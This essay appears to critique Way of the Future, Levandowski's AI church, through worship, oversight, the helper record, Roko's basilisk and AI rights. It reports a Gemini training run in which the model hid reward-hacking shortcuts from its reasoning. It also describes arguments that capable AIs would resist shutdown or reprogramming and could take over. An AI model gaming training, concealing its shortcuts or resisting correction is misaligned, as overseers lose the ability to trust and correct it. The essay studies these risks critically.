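Levandowski complained that people cannot measure other gods, but his own standard for a god, a machine a billion times smarter than a person, cannot be measured either. Intelligence has no unit, and IQ tests only rank people against one another, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, and a score of 100 billion would mean nothing. Speed does have a unit, but an ordinary laptop already does arithmetic more than a billion times faster than any person. By WOTF's own rule about testing, a billionfold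 difference in intelligence doesn't exist. If "a billion times smarter" is just a figure of speech for "enormously smarter", it cannot mark the point at which a clever machine becomes a god.

AI already surpasses experts in parts of mathematics, so mathematics is a useful example for considering what ability deserves. A brilliant proof is a reason to believe the theorem and to admire whatever produced it. Mathematicians can accept the proof because they, or a proof-checking program, can check every line, and they should reject it if one line is wrong, even if the previous hundred proofs were perfect. Revering the AI would not help them judge the proof. Levandowski might answer that a god would excel at everything, not just mathematics. That would give people more to admire, but it would still be unclear why admiration should turn into worship.

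The same progress weakens criticisms that rely on AI's limits. Nadin (2017), in *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest*, counts Levandowski among the believers in a "theology of the machine". He argues that people mistake an abstract model of computation for human thinking, and that digital computing can at most mimic the creative side of life. That last claim has become harder to defend. Nadin opens with a passage from Isaiah about a man who burns half a block of wood to cook his dinner and wonders whether to bow to the rest. The passage is effective mockery of idols, but humble materials don't settle what a thing is worth, since people consist of ordinary matter too.

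### Idolatry and old anxieties

The Catholic Church objects more firmly. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Pope Francis approved, calls it idolatry to substitute "an artifact of human making" for God. The Vatican considers AI potentially more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak, or seem to. It therefore sees danger in the same ability to converse that Levandowski presents as his god's great advantage.

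The charge of idolatry will persuade only people who already believe in God. But the Vatican also argues that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, because human minds design it, human writing trains it and human labour keeps it running. Humanity then "becomes enslaved to its own work". An atheist could accept much of this. The Vatican is less convincing when it calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", since a system that people trained can still outdo them. But its note also measures a person's perfection by "the depth of their charity" and not by how much the person knows, and more ability would not help a machine meet that standard.

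Epstein, the humanist chaplain, thinks computing culture keeps recycling the themes of traditional religion because people evolved these patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. People wish they controlled their own destinies, so they imagine that forces far beyond them are "both subject to our logic and interested in our thoughts". Epstein would rather they cared for one another and accepted that they will die. His account helps to explain why a listening god would appeal to engineers who reject religion. But it doesn't show that the engineers are wrong, because people can want something because it comforts them and still get it.

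McArthur is much more sympathetic. He argues that AI-based religions could give people meaning and community, and that they deserve the same respect and legal protection as older faiths. Freedom of worship is a good reason to leave WOTF's members alone, but it also covers worship of things that don't merit it, so it doesn't show that an AI is worthy of worship.

### What worship would do to human oversight

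People oversee an AI by checking what it does, correcting it and, if necessary, switching it off. They can do this only while they are willing to conclude that it is wrong. Uyar expects a long run of successes to make people less willing, until they accept the system's decisions without question, a state he calls "technocratic theocracy". Followers who disagreed with the machine would then blame their own limited understanding. They would be most likely to excuse the decisions that looked worst to them, which are the ones overseers most need to question.

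Deferring to a better judge is often sensible. A patient who overrules a good doctor on a hunch, for example, will usually do worse. But the patient can get a second opinion and can stop trusting the doctor after enough mistakes, whereas religious devotion often survives disappointment. Worshippers can still question their god, as Abraham does in Genesis when he bargains over the fate of Sodom. But the people who oversee an AI are responsible for correcting its errors, a responsibility Abraham did not have toward God.

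Worship could also make an AI harder to correct. In February 2023, as McArthur recounts, the makers of the chatbot Replika suddenly stopped it from talking explicitly about sex. Users who believed they were in a relationship with it were so distressed that forum moderators posted suicide prevention hotlines. McArthur fears that a similar change to a chatbot with worshippers could cause anguish and might even lead some of them to turn violent against its designers. A company that expected this reaction might delay a necessary correction.

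McArthur warns that the owners of a worshipped AI system could exploit that worship to collect personal data, sell products, win votes and organise intimidation of their critics. Followers would be obeying a company while believing they were obeying a god. However, he expects AI religions to be diverse and to lack priests, with chatbots telling different users different things, which would make it harder for one company to direct them all. Another problem, specific to WOTF, was that it wanted AI professionals as members, so some worshippers might have been people whose job was to find the machine's faults.

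## How machines are meant to come to see people as friends

Way of the Future (WOTF) expects machines to end up in charge, and people's welfare would then depend on how the machines choose to treat them. On its 2017 website, WOTF suggested three ways to earn the machines' goodwill: raising AI like a gifted child, giving machines rights, and keeping a record of who has helped.

### Elders, pets and livestock

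Levandowski hoped that machines would see people as beloved elders, but he also asked whether people would rather be pets or livestock. According to Gizmodo, he explained that people give pets medical attention, food, grooming and entertainment, but that he wouldn't want to deal with an animal that bites, attacks and barks.

This is a poor argument for being friendly, because livestock such as cattle and sheep are docile and farmers send them to slaughter anyway. Pets are safer because their owners are fond of them, and few pets earn that fondness by being useful. Recording who has been useful to machines is therefore an odd way to get machines to treat people as pets.

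Elders are a better model, but grown children usually look after their parents out of affection formed over years of depending on them. They may also worry about what the rest of the family would think. According to Business Insider, Levandowski "would love" the machine to feel something similar, but he didn't explain why it would.

### The record of helpers

WOTF planned to keep a record of "who has done what (and for how long)" to help the Transition. It didn't explain what would count as help, who would check the entries or how a machine would come to read them. There is no public sign that WOTF started the record, and if it did, it is unclear what happened to it when the organisation dissolved in 2020.

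A machine capable of running the planet would hardly need the church's record of who had supported it. It could presumably identify those people from emails, published papers and the payrolls of AI companies, which are all harder to fake than a church's list. The record could also harm people. WOTF wanted machines to see who was friendly "and who is not", so the record would expose anyone who had declined to help. A government trying to prevent a takeover might also use it to identify supporters.

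The record makes more sense as a recruiting tool. A peaceful Transition would benefit even people who had done nothing to bring it about, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to others. Some charities address the same problem by putting donors' names on a wall. A record could motivate volunteers even if no machine ever read it. But WOTF presented it as something for machines to see, so its value depends on what they would do with it.

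### Why would a machine reward past help?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might want to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on every beach. The thesis means that people can't infer gratitude from intelligence, though it doesn't predict that machines will be unfriendly. Even a morally wise superintelligence might conclude that it should treat everyone alike, whether or not they had helped it.

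If the sand-counting machine took charge, its helpers would already have done their work, and nothing it did afterward could change that. Rewarding them would use resources it could put toward counting. It would do so only if it valued gratitude for its own sake, or if it cared about its reputation because it would need more help later. The more complete its control, the less help it would need. WOTF's record is supposed to prepare people for a machine that doesn't depend on them, but it would work best with a machine that still did.

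The way today's AI systems are trained gives WOTF's argument some support. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people returning favours, so a grateful machine is more likely than it would be if developers picked its goals at random. Nobody knows whether that gratitude would last through further training.

An example with invented numbers shows what a would-be helper has to estimate. Let *t* be the chance that a superintelligence takes charge, *V* the value to one person of good treatment rather than bad, and *c* the cost of helping. Let *h* be the chance that the machine treats a helper well and *n* the chance that it treats a non-helper well. The expected gain from helping is then

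*t* × *V* × (*h* − *n*) − *c*.

The table assumes that *t* is 50%, *V* is 1,000 and *c* is 10.

| The machine's attitude | *h* | *n* | Expected gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful to helpers | 60% | 50% | +40 |
| Kind to everyone | 95% | 95% | −10 |
| Harsh to everyone | 5% | 5% | −10 |
| Distrustful of helpers | 40% | 50% | −60 |

Only the difference between *h* and *n* matters, so helping is as pointless with a machine that treats everyone well as with one that treats everyone badly. With these numbers, a helper breaks even if helping raises the chance of good treatment by just two percentage points. If helping lowers that chance by the same amount, it is a mistake.

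A machine might have reason to distrust the people who helped it. Machiavelli warned in *The Prince* that whoever makes another person powerful is ruined, because the new ruler distrusts the cleverness or force that put him there. Someone who sided with a machine because it was going to win might side with its successor for the same reason. A machine that valued loyalty might prefer people who had stuck with their own species, and it could use WOTF's record to see whom to avoid. Someone who considers gratitude and distrust equally likely, and equally strong, should expect helping to leave them 10 worse off.

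The formula also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If helping means speeding up a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align, it raises *t* and may lower both *h* and *n* for the whole population.

### Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because believers gain an infinite reward if they are right and lose little if they are wrong. WOTF's record presents people with a similar bet, though with finite stakes. The usual objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and one might punish people for worshipping another. This problem is a practical one for AI, because several companies are building competing systems. The system that prevailed might be one trained to keep people in control, and it might disapprove of people listed as having worked to hand control over.

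Pascal also expected people who took his wager to become sincere, and advised them to go to Mass and behave like believers until they believed. WOTF planned to record only what people did and when, but a superintelligence could probably tell who had signed up for the reward.

WOTF's record also resembles Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the user Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. Fear of that punishment would make people help now. The basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, and the name fits because only people who have heard of the idea are supposed to be in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years.

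There is no evidence that Levandowski took his idea from the basilisk or had heard of it. WOTF didn't threaten punishment either, although a machine could use a list of unfriendly people to punish them. But both ideas have the same weakness. By the time the machine can reward or punish people, they have already helped or failed to help. WOTF offered no answer to this problem. Roko tried to get around it with an unusual theory of rational choice, on which a machine might carry out a threat because people in the past had predicted that it would. That requires people today to predict the policy of a mind that doesn't exist yet, in enough detail for its policy to depend on their prediction.

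### The gifted child

Levandowski's comparison of AI to a gifted child is much more promising than WOTF's plan to record who has helped the machines, and it is the closest WOTF comes to alignment. He told Wired that parents who worry about a child let it play with others, encourage it and "try to fix it". If this upbringing worked, the machine would treat people well because it was good, and nobody would need the record.

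Gizmodo's writer replied that parents also set reasonable boundaries and get advice from behaviour specialists, and that they don't worship the child. This is fair, since parents don't let even a gifted six-year-old drive, and the child may still grow up to be a good driver. AI developers can likewise train a model to behave well and restrict what it can do until they have reason to trust it, although WOTF presents teaching and confinement as alternatives.

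Parents also have a big advantage, because children are naturally inclined to become attached to the people who raise them and to mind their disapproval. AI developers have to create any such inclination themselves. In reinforcement learning, one of their main methods, a model attempts many tasks, and an automated process strengthens whatever earned a high score and weakens whatever earned a low one. The model may learn something quite different from what the developers intended.

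*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a good example of this that Google found in a training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally reached the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at length.

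During training, terms related to such cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of cheating are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the training was working. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less.

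This was a small run unrelated to any released model, and the signs of cheating are an indirect measure. Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The result is also a problem for the advice to teach a machine right from wrong, because the model responded to correction partly by disclosing less, as children can when their parents punish them for owning up.

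Researchers are still trying to work out which parts of training produce which traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion. It would be unfair to blame WOTF for having no method in 2017, when specialists are still looking for one nine years later. But WOTF used the comparison to argue that people should not fear AI, and without a method the comparison gives them little reason not to.

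### Rights for intelligent machines

WOTF wanted to give machines rights for showing intelligence and compared them with animals, but intelligence may be the wrong test. People don't usually protect animals for being intelligent. A stupid dog has the same legal protection from cruelty as a clever one, because both can suffer. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it, and many philosophers think this depends on being able to feel. Today's AI systems would arguably have moral status already if intelligence were enough, but nobody knows whether they can feel.

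WOTF also conflated two reasons for giving machines rights: machines might deserve them, and having rights might make machines less likely to turn against people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for the second reason much more carefully in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and their argument doesn't require AI to be conscious.

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. Under current law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. If it shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI will resist, because being switched off or reprogrammed would stop it from achieving its goals. The company, and perhaps the government, will then try harder to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what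 the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

The table illustrates this with invented payoffs, people's first and the AI's second.

| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

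Salib and Goldstein think the obvious remedy, promising not to switch AIs off arbitrarily, would probably fail because people couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring such a right as AIs became more capable. The right would also help AIs only by making people correspondingly worse off. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes the same point about the right not to suffer needless harm, which people have granted to some animals, and predicts that it would do little for human safety. WOTF's comparison with animals suggests this kind of right.

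Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. An AI might sell people a cure for a deadly cancer in exchange for computing power. The two sides could make billions of small deals that left both better off, and an attack would end this trade. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't be enough, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Suppose the small deals are worth 5 to each side. Peace is now worth 8 to each, while attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 4, so neither side wants to attack first. Each would still fight back if it expected an attack, so the two sides would still need some trust. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines, as long as the AIs didn't expect people to shut them down anyway.

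All this depends on the balance of power. Let *P* be what the AI gets from peace without trade, *g* its gain from trading with people, and *T* what it gets by attacking people who are not attacking it. The AI does better by keeping peace with peaceful people only if *P* + *g* > *T*. As the AI grows stronger, *T* rises because it loses less in winning, and *g* may fall because people have less to sell. With *P* at 3, if *T* rose to 7 and *g* fell to 0.5, the AI would get 3.5 from peace and 7 from an attack.

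Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even if an AI were better than people at every task, its time might be so valuable that it would gain by paying people to do the less important work. This effect, which economists call comparative advantage, is a good reason to think that *g* would stay above zero for some time, but the AI might gain more still by taking the land and electricity that people use. Salib and Goldstein also discuss many ways in which conflict could still break out with these rights in place. Their proposal is most convincing while people and AIs have roughly equal power, which for WOTF is at best a stage on the way to machines being in charge.

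After that stage, people would be the ones relying on promises. Levandowski hoped the machine would decide that humans should still have rights, but it would have the same credibility problem that people have now, because nobody could make it keep its word.

### Should people be kind to machines anyway?

AI companies have begun to consider whether their models can suffer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from November 12 (Business Standard, *Can AI "feel" pain?*, 2026). The ban applies only in extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban is more like a law against animal cruelty than the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, because it restricts users without giving the models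 any rights they could enforce.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He may be right, but he can't know this for certain, and Anthropic's rule has no downside for most users. His other objection, which bears more directly on WOTF, is that protecting the welfare of models is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). Salib and Goldstein would expect a capable AI to resist being switched off because it had goals, even if nobody had told it that it mattered. If they are right, avoiding the subject in training would not remove the danger, though discussing it might still make the danger worse.

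Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Corporations give his concern some support, because they are legal persons that can own property, and their shareholders are usually not liable for damage the corporation does. If an AI could also own property, its developer might arrange for it to take the blame and the debts while the developer kept the profits.
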